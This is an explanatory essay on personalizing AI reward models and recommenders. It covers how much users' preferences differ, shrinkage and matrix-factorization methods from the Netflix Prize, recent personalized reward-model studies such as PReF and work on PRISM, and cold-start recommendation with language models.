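Asking each user the same question twice would distinguish the two populations. A user who picks a favorite 90% of the time makes the same choice twice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while one who picks it 70% of the time does so 58% of the time. A model can be more accurate than the repeat agreement rate, since it can be right 90% of the time when agreement is 82%. A designer who used the agreement rate as the upper limit on accuracy would therefore underestimate how much an individual model could add.

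### Three datasets with different amounts of disagreement

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on three sets of comparisons. They call a comparison controversial if any user disagrees with the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the "users" are | Simulated characters | Human annotators | Reward models |
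| Number of users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Controversial | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Highly controversial | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Majority vote matches each user's choice | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Users' consistency | Perfect | Unknown | Perfect |

In P-SOUPS, the simulated characters have opposite preferences for expertise, amount of information and style, so they almost always disagree by design. TL;DR contains human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people.

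The two measures of disagreement can rank datasets differently. Personal-LLM has more controversial comparisons than TL;DR but fewer highly controversial ones, partly because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one dissenter. The share of highly controversial comparisons is probably the better guide to how much an individual model could add, since such a model has little to gain on average from a comparison with only one dissenter.

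Dong and colleagues then trained reward models on each set, comparing a pooled model, a separate model for each user, and several methods that share information between users. When users disagreed strongly, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36%. Separate models did well, and a method that learned shared and personal preferences together beat them by up to 6%. The gain over the pooled model was largest on P-SOUPS and small on TL;DR, as expected from the room for personalization in each set. Some of the individual models also lost accuracy on tests of safety and reasoning.

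This is encouraging for the measure but not a strong test of it. Three datasets are too few to establish much of a pattern, and the two with large gains have artificial users who never contradict themselves. On the third dataset, the only one with human data, nearly all the methods performed about equally well.

It is also hard to calculate how much an individual model could add on the human data, since nobody asked the annotators the same question twice. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based on survey research that considers a reliability coefficient of 0.7 to 0.9 desirable. That coefficient works like a correlation and does not measure the share of repeated choices that match, so it is only a rough guide to the highest accuracy a model could reach. If 90% accuracy were the limit, an individual model could improve on the majority vote's 81%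 to 87% by at most 3 to 9 points.

The true figure may be larger, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people choosing at random between two options would still each match their group's majority 69% of the time. A reward model that has never seen a person's choice has no such advantage. A fair measure of the population model would leave each person out of the majority used to predict their choices.

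The five annotators may also be unusual. Dong and colleagues picked those who had labeled the most examples, and people who judge thousands of summaries may come to apply similar standards. Someone who wants a summary for their own use may care more about particular details.

More comparisons from the same five people wouldn't solve this. In a theoretical analysis of how many raters a reward model needs, Barreto and colleagues show that the possible error has one part due to variation within each person's choices and another due to differences between people. Collecting more choices per person shrinks only the first part, so reducing the second requires more people. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a new rater. By the same reasoning, a survey measuring how much users in a population disagree should collect two choices from each of 500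 people rather than 200 choices from each of five.

The analysis also shows that an individual model can be a disadvantage when everyone has the same preferences. The best individual model is then no better than the best population model, and a system that allows for differences between users may need more data to reach the same accuracy, because it has to learn that those differences do not exist.

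### Is a pooled model good enough?

Reward models trained on pooled comparisons already shape assistants that serve hundreds of millions of people. If most of those people are satisfied, individual models might add too little to justify their cost, complexity and risk. The TL;DR result gives this view some support, as does the Netflix split, in which taste accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

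The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives two replies. The first is that satisfied users may not know how much better a personalized assistant would be, because they have nothing to compare theirs with. The second is that overall satisfaction figures hide differences between people, since an assistant that serves the majority well may consistently serve people with other preferences poorly.

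The Personal-LLM data show how an average can hide such a person. The majority vote matched one of the eight simulated users only 33% of the time, so giving that user the opposite answer every time would have worked twice as well. If it had matched each of the other seven 90% of the time, the average would still have been 83%. The pooled reward model also failed this user, while the separate model served them well. The method that shared information between users was more accurate on average but only partly succeeded for this user. However, this user was a reward model, and in the human data the majority matched even the worst-served annotator 81% of the time.

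Gârbacea also argues that mismatches accumulate. A person may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style all at once. Suppose 60% of people share the majority preference on each, and the preferences are independent. Then only 0.6³ = 22% agree with the majority on all three, so an assistant designed for the average would mismatch the other 78% in some respect. If 90% share each majority preference, 73% agree on all three. Her claim that a pooled model fits almost nobody therefore holds if opinion is closely divided on many questions, but not if most questions have a clear majority.

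She calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. This holds in the game, where the player knows each user's preferences exactly. A real system has to estimate them, and mistakes can hurt users whom the pooled model already served well. For example, Ma and colleagues found that raw user histories made generic reward models less accurate.

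The evidence of benefit is also weaker than one would expect from the argument. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalized baselines on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. Those are offline results, and because they are averages, they can hide a badly served minority, as satisfaction figures can. The live test at swissinfo.ch measured real behavior, but a click doesn't show that a reader was glad to have read the story.

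### Measurements that would settle the question

A pooled model's average accuracy of 80% can come from very different populations. In one, the model is right about 80% of the time for every user, and each person disagrees with the majority now and then. In another, it is right 88% of the time for 85% of users and 35% of the time for the remaining 15%. If people are consistent enough for a model to reach 90% accuracy, an individual model could add up to 10 points for each user in the first population. In the second, it could add up to 2 points for most users and 55 for the minority. The pooled model can fairly be called "good enough" for the first population, but the second is the case Gârbacea warns about.

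To tell whether the same people keep disagreeing with the majority or everyone does so occasionally, researchers could report accuracy for each user, not just the average. This takes a lot of data. With 100 choices from one person, the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 10 points either way. Another method, which needs less data per person, is to give each person two separate sets of questions. If the people who disagree with the majority on the first set also disagree on the second, there is a stable minority, even if no single person's score is precise. If mostly different people disagree on the second set, everyone is in the minority occasionally.

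Researchers also need to repeat some questions after a delay. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a person who often disagrees with the majority has unusual preferences or chooses carelessly, and an individual model helps only in the first case. Dong and colleagues cite evidence that people are less consistent when the options barely differ and when they have no strong opinion on the subject, so the repeated questions should ideally compare real answers, with some pairs more alike than others.

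Gârbacea points out that satisfied users have nothing to compare with, so a live experiment is needed. A developer could give each participant personalized answers in some randomly chosen conversations and answers from the best generic model in the others, without saying which is which, and ask for a judgment after each. The results would show how much people gain on average and whether some get worse service than before. Comparing the gains with each person's room for improvement would show how much of the possible gain the system achieves.

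The generic model in this experiment should receive everything the user writes in the conversation. People who want short answers can ask for them, and a generic assistant will usually comply, so much of the difference between users may already appear in their prompts. Gârbacea argues that having to repeat such instructions is a burden, so the experiment should also record how often people correct or rephrase their requests. Users might rate a personalized assistant's answers no higher but need fewer instructions to get them.

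## Learning one person's preferences from a few examples

Even where people differ enough to make individual models worthwhile, most people provide little evidence of their preferences. The Netflix table is about 99% empty, and although users average about 200 ratings, many have far fewer. As Koren notes, Netflix took its test ratings from the last nine films that each user had rated, so someone with 20 ratings counted as much as someone with 2,000. To win, competitors had to predict light users well too, which meant combining a little evidence about each person with a lot of evidence about everyone else. Developers of personalized reward models now do much the same.

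### When a person's own average misleads

The simplest personal quantity is b_u, how far a user tends to rate above or below the level that the film averages predict. Suppose that users' true tendencies have mean zero and variance t², and that each rating's deviation from the predicted level differs from the user's tendency by a random amount with variance s².

A population model treats everyone's tendency as zero, so its expected squared error is t². A system that relies only on the person's n ratings uses their raw average, whose expected squared error is s²/n. The raw average is better only if s²/n is less than t², which means

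n > s²/t²

With fewer ratings than that, the system would do better to ignore the person's data. But it can do better still with shrinkage, which pulls an estimate based on few observations toward the population average. The system multiplies the raw average by a weight w between 0 and 1, and the expected squared error becomes

(1 − w)² t² + w² s²/n

A small w discards something real about the person, while a large w lets through random variation. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

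w = n / (n + s²/t²)

With this weight, the shrunk estimate's error equals (1 − w) × t², which is less than the population model's error. It also equals w × s²/n, which is less than the raw average's error. Both comparisons hold however many ratings the user has given. The table shows the errors as multiples of t² when s² is ten times t².

| Ratings from the user | Weight on the user's own average | Error of population average | Error of raw personal average | Error of shrunk estimate |
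|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Koren's quick method of estimating b_u has the same form:

b_u = Σ (r_ui − μ − b_i) / (10 + n)

Dividing by 10 + n instead of n is the same as multiplying the raw average by n/(n + 10). If a user's ratings average one star above the prediction, the formula sets b_u to 0.23 after 3 ratings, 0.75 after 30 and 0.91 after 100. Koren used a constant of 25 for films, so a film with 25 ratings keeps half of its raw deviation from the average.

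He chose both constants by trying different values on held-out ratings, but the errors that Feuerverger and colleagues list allow a rough check. Predicting each film's average gives a squared error of about 1.11, and adding a fixed average for each user lowers it to 0.97. Differences between users therefore account for about 0.14, and the remaining 0.97 is about seven times as large, which is reasonably close to 10 for such a simple model.

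Shrinkage is best on average across people, but it can be worse than the raw average for an unusual person. For a user whose true tendency is three standard deviations from the population average and who has given three ratings, the shrunk estimate has an expected squared error of 5.5 in the table's units, against 3.3 for the raw average. If tendencies follow a bell curve, only about 2% of people are unusual enough for shrinkage to do worse after three ratings, but they are the people Gârbacea worries about.

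### Describing taste with a short list of numbers

A harsh grader and a generous one may like the same films, so b_u doesn't help to choose between films. A separate estimate of each user's liking for each film would need 17,770 numbers per person. Matrix factorization needs far fewer. In its simplest form it predicts a rating from the taste term of the last section alone:

r̂_ui = q_i·p_u

Both q_i, for the film, and p_u, for the user, are short lists of the same length, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Nobody enters these values, and Koren notes that some of the entries may have no obvious meaning. The system learns them by minimizing

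Σ (r_ui − q_i·p_u)² + λ (‖q_i‖² + ‖p_u‖²)

over the known ratings, where ‖q_i‖² is the sum of the squared entries in the list and λ sets the size of the penalty on large values. In practice the procedure is as follows:

1. Subtract the baseline (the overall, user and film averages), so that the lists only have to explain taste.
2. Choose the length of the lists and fill them with small random numbers.
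3. Hold the films' lists fixed and find the best list for each user. Then hold the users' lists fixed and find the best list for each film.
4. Repeat until the error on held-out ratings stops falling.
5. Multiply the lists to predict the missing ratings, and add the baseline back.

Take the new subscriber who gave five stars to three military films and two stars to two romantic comedies. Suppose that the baseline predicts 3.7 for all five films and that the system has learned one number per film, +1 for the three military films and −1 for the romantic comedies. Her ratings are 1.3 above the baseline three times and 1.7 below it twice. The best value for her own number is

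p = (3 × 1.3 + 2 × 1.7) / (5 + λ) = 7.3 / (5 + λ)

Without a penalty, p is 1.46, and the system would predict 5.4 stars for a war film with a baseline of 3.9, which is more than the scale allows. If λ is 5, p falls to 0.73 and the prediction falls to 4.6. The war film still ranks above a romantic comedy with a baseline of 4.4, the highest in the catalogue, which gets 3.7. The penalty shrinks p, with λ in place of s²/t².

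Five ratings are enough here because all of them, including the low ones, help determine a single number. The system learns the films' numbers from everyone else's ratings. The data include more than 100 million ratings, about 5,600 for the average film, so the system can learn what distinguishes films much more precisely than it can learn about any one viewer. Longer lists of numbers can describe finer differences in taste, but five ratings can't determine 50 numbers, so the penalty keeps most of them close to zero and the prediction stays close to the baseline.

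Koren's preferred version, SVD++, also uses which films a user chose to rate. It gives each film a second list of numbers and describes a user partly by adding up those lists for every film the user rated, whatever the rating. Someone who has rated only three horror films has probably revealed something about their taste, even if all three ratings were average. Because the second lists belong to the films, the system doesn't have to learn any extra numbers for each user.

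### Old ratings and passing moods

Koren found that predictions were best when old ratings kept their full weight. To account for changing tastes, he tried reducing the weight of ratings as they aged, at many rates of decay, both in matrix factorization and in a method based on similar films. Predictions improved as he slowed the decay. Users did change over the years, but much of their old taste persisted. Their old ratings also helped to show which films go together, which improved predictions for other people.

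The opposite was true for the popularity lists of Ji and colleagues, where counting only the last month's ratings did much better than counting the whole history. The difference is probably due to the amount of data. A month of ratings from everyone is still a large sample, while one person may have rated nothing in that time. A designer can therefore discard old ratings quickly in the population model but should be more reluctant to do so in the individual one.

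Instead of discarding old ratings, Koren relied on the gradual drift and daily adjustment already in his baseline:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u·dev_u(t) + b_u,t

Here b_u is the user's lasting tendency, α_u is the user's own rate of drift, and b_u,t is the daily adjustment. The function dev_u(t) is the number of days between day t and the average date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4, so ten times as many days produce only about 2.5 times as much drift.

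Koren has to set that adjustment to zero on any future date, but he describes its purpose as a kind of data cleaning. Suppose someone with 20 ordinary ratings rates ten more films one star too high on a cheerful evening. Without the adjustment, the raw average of all 30 ratings rises by a third of a star, and the system carries that error into every later prediction. With it, the model attributes most of the extra star to that evening, and the estimate it uses for later predictions hardly changes.

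An assistant has the same problem when a user who normally likes detailed explanations asks for one-line answers for a day because of a deadline. If the assistant gave recent conversations the most weight, it would mistake that day's requests for a new preference. The film method would treat them as specific to that day and leave the longer-term estimate unchanged. However, Koren's evidence comes from star ratings, and some of what an assistant learns goes out of date faster. For example, a person who has become fluent in a programming language no longer wants beginner's explanations, even if they often asked for them a year ago.

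### Shared features with personal weights

The reward model of Barreto and colleagues, with its shared answer features and personal weights, has the same structure as matrix factorization. The score that user h gives to answer y to prompt x is

r_h(x,y) = φ(x,y)·w_h

where φ(x,y) is the list of features, which a language model computes from the text, and w_h is the list of weights. To serve a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights to that user's choices. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

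Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. The reward model was not given these properties and learned its own features from the raters' choices. For 500 users not included in training, it correctly predicted about 70% of choices after ten examples from each. It adapted well with thirty examples, and more helped only slightly.

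Two alternatives did poorly. One fitted personal weights on top of an ordinary reward model, trained without labels showing who made each choice. It did no better than the generic model because the pooled training had not produced features that distinguished one rater from another. Developers who discard rater labels may therefore be unable to add personal weights later. The other alternative, a more flexible neural network, had too many parameters for ten examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at chance when given the same ten examples in their prompt. This is weak evidence about what current assistants can infer from examples, because both models date from 2024 and few real people judge answers by the number of adverbs.

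### Why the number of raters matters

The features are useful to a new person only if the people who supplied the training data varied enough. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error over the whole population. For m raters with n choices each, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

(1/3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm × (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

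V_within is the variance of the model's error across one person's choices. V_between is the variance, across people, of each person's average error. Only V_within is divided by n, so the limit approaches zero only as m grows.

For example, when V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%, with errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.047 if 100 raters make ten choices each. Unlimited choices from those 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042, but collecting the 1,000 choices from 1,000 different raters would lower it to 0.020.

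Asking each rater for only one choice reveals almost nothing about that rater's own weights, which the system needs to learn features that distinguish people. It is more practical to recruit many raters and ask each for a modest number of choices. The result is an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller.

### A test with human volunteers

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a method very similar to that of Barreto and colleagues, and tests it with people. Both methods score an answer by adding up shared features, weighted for each user. PReF puts users' choices in a table of users by answer pairs, factorizes the table to get starting values, and then refines those values with the Bradley-Terry formula. Penalizing large user weights, as in the film models, made training more stable.

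The paper's abstract describes the method as needing ten responses from a user, but the human test used 15. In that test, 28 volunteers each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned from the first 15 choices. For the other 15, volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o with default settings and a version adapted to them. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

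This is some of the most direct evidence that a few choices can improve an assistant's answers for real people. However, the study compared adapted answers with the default answer, not with answers adapted to another volunteer, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone would like. PReF learned its features entirely from simulated users, which probably made the test harder for it.

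The other results relied on language models as judges. With 84 simulated users, PReF's answers beat the original model's 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. PReF needed about 25 times less data than a separate model for each user to reach the same accuracy. Using more than six features helped little, so a few may be enough, at least for simulated tastes. When PReF selected each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about a user's preferences, it learned as much from 15 choices as from more than 40 on random questions.

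### Small gains from newer methods

Research in 2026 has focused on people who supply very little data. Three methods were tested on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries chose between chatbot answers.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user as a bell curve instead of a single set of weights. Its center is the system's best guess at the user's preferences, and its width shows how uncertain the guess is. More examples make the curve narrower, and consistent ones also make it narrower than contradictory ones do. The system compares the curve with a set of preference patterns shared by all users and gives more weight to the nearest patterns. If those patterns disagree about which answer is better, the predicted probability moves toward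 50%:

P = sigmoid( μ / √(1 + πσ²/8) )

Here μ is the average difference in score between the two answers across the patterns, and σ² measures how much the patterns disagree. If one answer leads by an average of one point, the predicted chance that the user prefers it is 73% when the patterns all agree, but 65% when σ² is 4. On PRISM, this adjustment reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The advantage over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9%, when the system had only one example from the user.

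*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to find a common set of weights that is a good starting point for adapting to each user. For each training user, the system adjusts the common weights using a few of the user's choices, tests the result on the user's other choices, and then changes the common weights so that the next adjustment will work better. A new user needs only one or a few small adjustments. These cannot move the weights far from their starting point, so the effect resembles shrinkage toward the common weights.

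The third method, *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model as the judge. The model reads some of the user's earlier choices, describes what the user probably wants in the current situation, turns this description into scoring criteria and grades each answer against them.

| Method | Data from each user | Generic model | Individual model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 5.7 conversations on average | 60.1% | 61.8% | 1.7 points |
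| Cai and colleagues | About 3 conversations to adapt, 3 to test | 64.4% | 64.9% | 0.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, one scoring | A sample of earlier choices | 63.3% | 65.3% | 2.0 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, repeated scoring and similar users | The same | 63.3% | 68.1% | 4.8 points |

The three generic models' scores differ by more than four points, so the choice of underlying model and test questions matters about as much as the personalization. Cai and colleagues also report a higher score of 65.3%, but with a newer underlying reward model than most of the competing methods used. Zhang and colleagues tested on a part of PRISM that earlier researchers had filtered to keep the choices that depend most on the person. Their generic model was also a simpler kind of judge, which may explain some of the gap.

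One of Cai and colleagues' results closely parallels the raw personal average. When they removed the meta-learning and fitted each user's weights independently, with about three conversations per person, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, more than a percentage point below the generic model. Several earlier personalized methods in the same comparison also failed to beat the generic model. More of them beat it on a set of Reddit summaries, with 50 choices from each new user.

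Cai and colleagues also found that accuracy for the bottom tenth of new users on PRISM was 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Some of these people may have preferences that the shared features can't express. But with so few test choices each, some would score below 50% by bad luck alone.

### Pooled models, separate models and similar people

The extreme alternative to sharing is a separate reward model for each user. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the pooled method that beat such models by up to 6% trains one model to predict each choice both with and without information about who made it. The model can then use what it learns from the whole group to predict each person's choices. A separate model has to learn even shared preferences, such as a dislike of answers that miss the question, from one person's choices.

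The comparison was less simple for new users. Dong and colleagues simulated new users with reward models, whose choices are always consistent, and gave each method 30, 100 or 300 choices from each user. One method, Group Preference Optimization, trains a small network to predict a user's next choice from their past ones. It came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000 choices. It did less well on human choices from PRISM, where Cai and colleagues measured 64.2% for this method and 64.4% for the generic model. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it scored six points below the generic model. PReF had a similar weakness in Lee and colleagues' simulated data, scoring 94% for users it had trained on but 81% for new ones, while the generic model scored about 90% for both. A method's accuracy on users it trained on is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

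A simpler method, used in the earliest recommenders, is to find the existing user most similar to the new one and copy that person's preferences. When Dong and colleagues applied the most similar user's reward model to a new user, it did only slightly better than the generic model. They had few existing users to choose from, so even the most similar one may not have been very similar.

P-GenRM used more neighbors. Zhang and colleagues sorted users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences. The system graded each answer several times from the user's own history and again from the histories of the most similar users, then added the two averages.

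| Gradings used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One from the user's own history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user's own history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 own, plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own, plus 16 similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, another collection of human choices between chatbot answers, adding eight similar users raised accuracy by one to two points, but adding 16 removed the whole gain and lowered accuracy below that of a single grading. On PRISM, using eight similar users without the person's own history was also less accurate than using the generic model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the task depends heavily on the individual. The standard errors on Chatbot Arena are about 1.4 to 1.9 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the same pattern appears on PRISM, where the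 standard errors are about half as large.

Part of the reason may be that the system gives the neighbors' average score the same weight as the user's own, whether it has seen three of the user's choices or 300. Shrinkage would reduce the neighbors' weight as the user's own data accumulated. It would also give less weight to the ninth through sixteenth most similar neighbors, who resemble the user less than the first eight do.

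### Where the film analogy weakens

Matrix factorization worked on the Netflix data because thousands of people had rated the same films, but different users seldom send an assistant the same request. The way the PRISM dataset was collected kept different people from judging the same prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model fill in judgments until each prompt had 50 users' preferences. They say that most available datasets have the same gap, which leaves the problem of learning shared features without a well-defined solution, and they call for a large dataset in which many people judge the same pairs of responses.

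Computing features from the text partly solves this problem. If Ann prefers a short answer about gardening and Joe prefers a short answer about tax, a model that can recognize brevity can place them near each other, although they have judged none of the same answers. This works only for qualities the model recognizes. A recommender learns a film's features from thousands of viewers' ratings, so the features can capture a quality that nobody has named, and further ratings correct them if they are wrong. A new answer has no ratings, so if the features computed from its text miss what the user cares about, there will be no further data about the answer to correct them.

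One person's preferences also vary more with an assistant than with a film service. The film service has roughly the same task every evening, but an assistant might help someone with a legal letter, a birthday poem and a broken program in a single afternoon. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. A single list of weights for that person would average the two. In their tests, a language model that wrote a new description of the user for each request predicted choices better than one that kept a single fixed description. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the scores were 69.1% against 67.7% on Chatbot Arena and 63.9% against 58.5% on PRISM.

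Estimating preferences separately for each kind of request makes the shortage of data worse. Suppose a user has made 30 choices, spread evenly over five kinds of request, and s² is again ten times t². The 30 choices together should get a weight of 0.75, but the six about any one kind of request should get only about 0.38. A designer can reduce this loss by shrinking in two stages, first pulling the estimate for one kind of request, such as legal letters, toward what the person wants in general, and then pulling that general estimate toward the population average. Someone who has never asked for a legal letter would then get answers based on their other requests, and only a person with no history would get the population's preferences unchanged.

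## Using general knowledge and questions to serve a new user

A service can often do better than relying on the population average for a user with no history, because the user may have supplied an age, a job title or a sentence about what they like, and because the service can ask questions. Recommender designers have long relied on popular items, demographic groups, item descriptions and sign-up questionnaires for new users. Language models add general knowledge about people and can use preferences stated in ordinary words.

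### How recommenders handle a cold start

The simplest remedy is to show new users whatever is popular. Ji and colleagues' popularity lists worked best for people with few ratings, so this is a sensible place to start. But it gives the service little information about new users, because watching a film that everyone watches reveals almost nothing about how a person differs from others.

A service can also use the groups a new user belongs to. Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, tested how much this information helps. They gave each system 50 items, including three the user had chosen, and counted how many of the three it ranked in its top ten. A random ranking would put 20% of them there on average.

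| What the system had | Keyword matching | GPT-4.1 | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: age, gender and occupation | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| Films: one film the user had liked | 39% | 39% | 47% |
| Jobs: profile without work history | 32% | 28% | 41% |
| Jobs: profile with work history | 42% | 38% | 52% |

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system ranks items by how close they are to the user's text. For films, ranking by the user's age, gender and occupation was barely better than a random order, while using a single film the user had liked helped much more. A profile is far more useful for recommending jobs, probably because it describes the person's working life.

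The systems in the table match against item descriptions, which also help with new items. Collaborative filtering cannot recommend a film that nobody has rated, but a system that reads descriptions can. *ItemRAG* (2025) describes a recommender that gives a language model information about which products people buy together. Deleting all records of the tested products lowered its accuracy by only about 1% on average. However, the deletion only simulated new products, because few in the dataset were really new, and the language model's pretraining data may have included some of them. Descriptions also leave out qualities that nobody wrote down, and matching on descriptions tends to produce recommendations similar to what the user has already chosen.

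A sign-up questionnaire collects evidence directly, but users have to answer it before they get any benefit from the service. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, found that people took a median of 174 seconds to name five films they liked and another 175 seconds to name five they disliked. The answers may also reflect who users would like to be. Sanner and colleagues cite research on podcast listeners who subscribed to some programmes but listened to others.

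### Pretraining as knowledge of the population

Because pretraining text includes reviews and recommendations, a language model can act as a population model without any ratings. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) describes this using probabilities. When a prompt contains nothing about the user, the model's recommendations reflect P(item), its general estimate of what people choose. When the prompt contains a fact *a* about the user, they reflect P(item | *a*), its estimate of what people choose when *a* is true of them.

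A new subscriber might type that she likes tense war films and can't stand sentimental endings. Collaborative filtering can't use that sentence, but a language model can estimate what people who write such sentences tend to enjoy, which gives a better starting point than the average of all subscribers. Her later ratings can move the estimate away from that starting point, just as they move a shrunk estimate away from the population average.

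The people represented in a model's training text differ from the users of a particular service. Andre and colleagues found that models given no information about a user recommended mostly Western films, much as they did for users described as Western. *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026) also notes that the models are expensive to run, that writing good prompts takes expertise, and that it is unclear how well general pretraining carries over to a particular catalogue.

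### Stated preferences compared with ratings

Sanner and colleagues asked 153 people to write a short paragraph about the films they liked and another about those they disliked, and then to name five films of each kind. Writing about what they liked took a median of 67 seconds, well under half the time it took to name five favourites. Each person then rated 40 films. Twenty were random picks from the more popular part of the catalogue, and the other 20 came from two recommenders, one using the films the person had named and one using what the person had written.

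The language model was a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. It ranked the films by the probability it assigned to each title following the person's paragraph or list of favourites. In the version shown here, it also received three other people's answers as examples. The scores are NDCG, so higher is better.

| Ranking method | Randomly picked films | Films the person had not seen |
|---|---|---|
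| Random order | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular first | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Best collaborative filtering method | 0.644 | 0.577 |
| Language model, five favourite films | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| Language model, written paragraph | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Language model, both | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The margins of error are about 0.03 to 0.04, so the personal methods are indistinguishable. A paragraph that took about a minute to write was as useful as five named films, even though the language model had no training on film ratings. Neither combining the two kinds of evidence nor adding what people disliked clearly improved the rankings, and rankings based on dislikes alone were no better than the popularity list.

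The popularity list achieved more than three quarters of the paragraph method's gain over a random order on the randomly picked films, but less than half on unseen films, where a recommendation is most useful. The paragraphs were often vague, which may explain why they added so little beyond popularity. One person wrote that comedies made them happy and were fun to watch with friends, which is true of many people.

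Newer work suggests that the way a system uses a language model matters as much as the model's knowledge. In the tests by Kusano and colleagues, GPT-4.1 usually did worse than good embedding models. The best embedding models had learned from text generated by a language model, so they may have acquired some of its knowledge in a form better suited to ranking. Older embedding models did worse than keyword matching on jobs. GPT-4.1 had to choose and order ten items from 50 in a single reply, while PaLM scored each film separately, which may be an easier task. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may rank better. The users in these tests had not stated any preferences, so their results do not contradict the result for written paragraphs.

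### Do language models recommend only famous things?

Training text contains far more about famous films than obscure ones, so a language model might be expected to recommend blockbusters to everyone. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, measured this by comparing the popularity of the recommended films with that of the films each user had already watched:

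bias = average log popularity of recommended films − average log popularity of watched films

Popularity is the number of ratings a film has received. A bias of zero means the recommended films are as popular as the ones the user chose. With natural logarithms, a bias of 0.39 means the recommended films typically had about one and a half times as many ratings as the user's own choices.

| Recommender | Hit rate at ten | Popularity bias |
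|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 1.4% | 1.46 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar films | 28.2% | 0.96 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 41.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 8.1% | 0.39 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5.4% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, told to avoid blockbusters | 0.5% | −0.97 |

Most of the language models were less biased toward popular films than collaborative filtering was, but they were also far less accurate. The language models received only one user's viewing history, while the collaborative filtering methods used everyone's. They also had no list of the 10,000 films in the dataset, so some good suggestions may have counted as misses.

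When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to match the popularity of the user's earlier choices, its popularity bias fell slightly, to 0.34, and its hit rate fell to 6.5%. Simply telling it to recommend niche films pushed the bias well below zero and almost eliminated the hits. All these models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The experiment still shows that a model can recommend obscure films on request without finding the ones the user would like.

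### Adding a request to a feed

A stated preference can be combined with the record of a user's behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add it to the score that a feed already uses:

score(u,i,r) = Σ w_k f_k(u,i) + w_control × v(u,i,r)

Each f_k is a signal about user u and item i, such as the chance that the user will like a post, and w_k is its weight. The new term v estimates how well the item satisfies the user's written request r, and w_control sets how much the request counts.

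Having a language model judge every item for every request would be far too slow. Carroll and colleagues instead had a language model judge 220,000 examples, each pairing a film with a simulated request, and trained embedding models to reproduce its judgments as f(u,r)·g(i). This has the same form as matrix factorization, with one list of numbers for the request and one for the film. The system computes the films' lists in advance, so it only has to compute one list for each new request.

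Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tested the method. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with genre and decade filters alone, and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. Ratings for control were 5.4 and 4.4, and ratings for how easily people could express their preferences were 6.2 and 3.2. The share of recommended films that people had already seen fell from 15% without requests to 5% with them.

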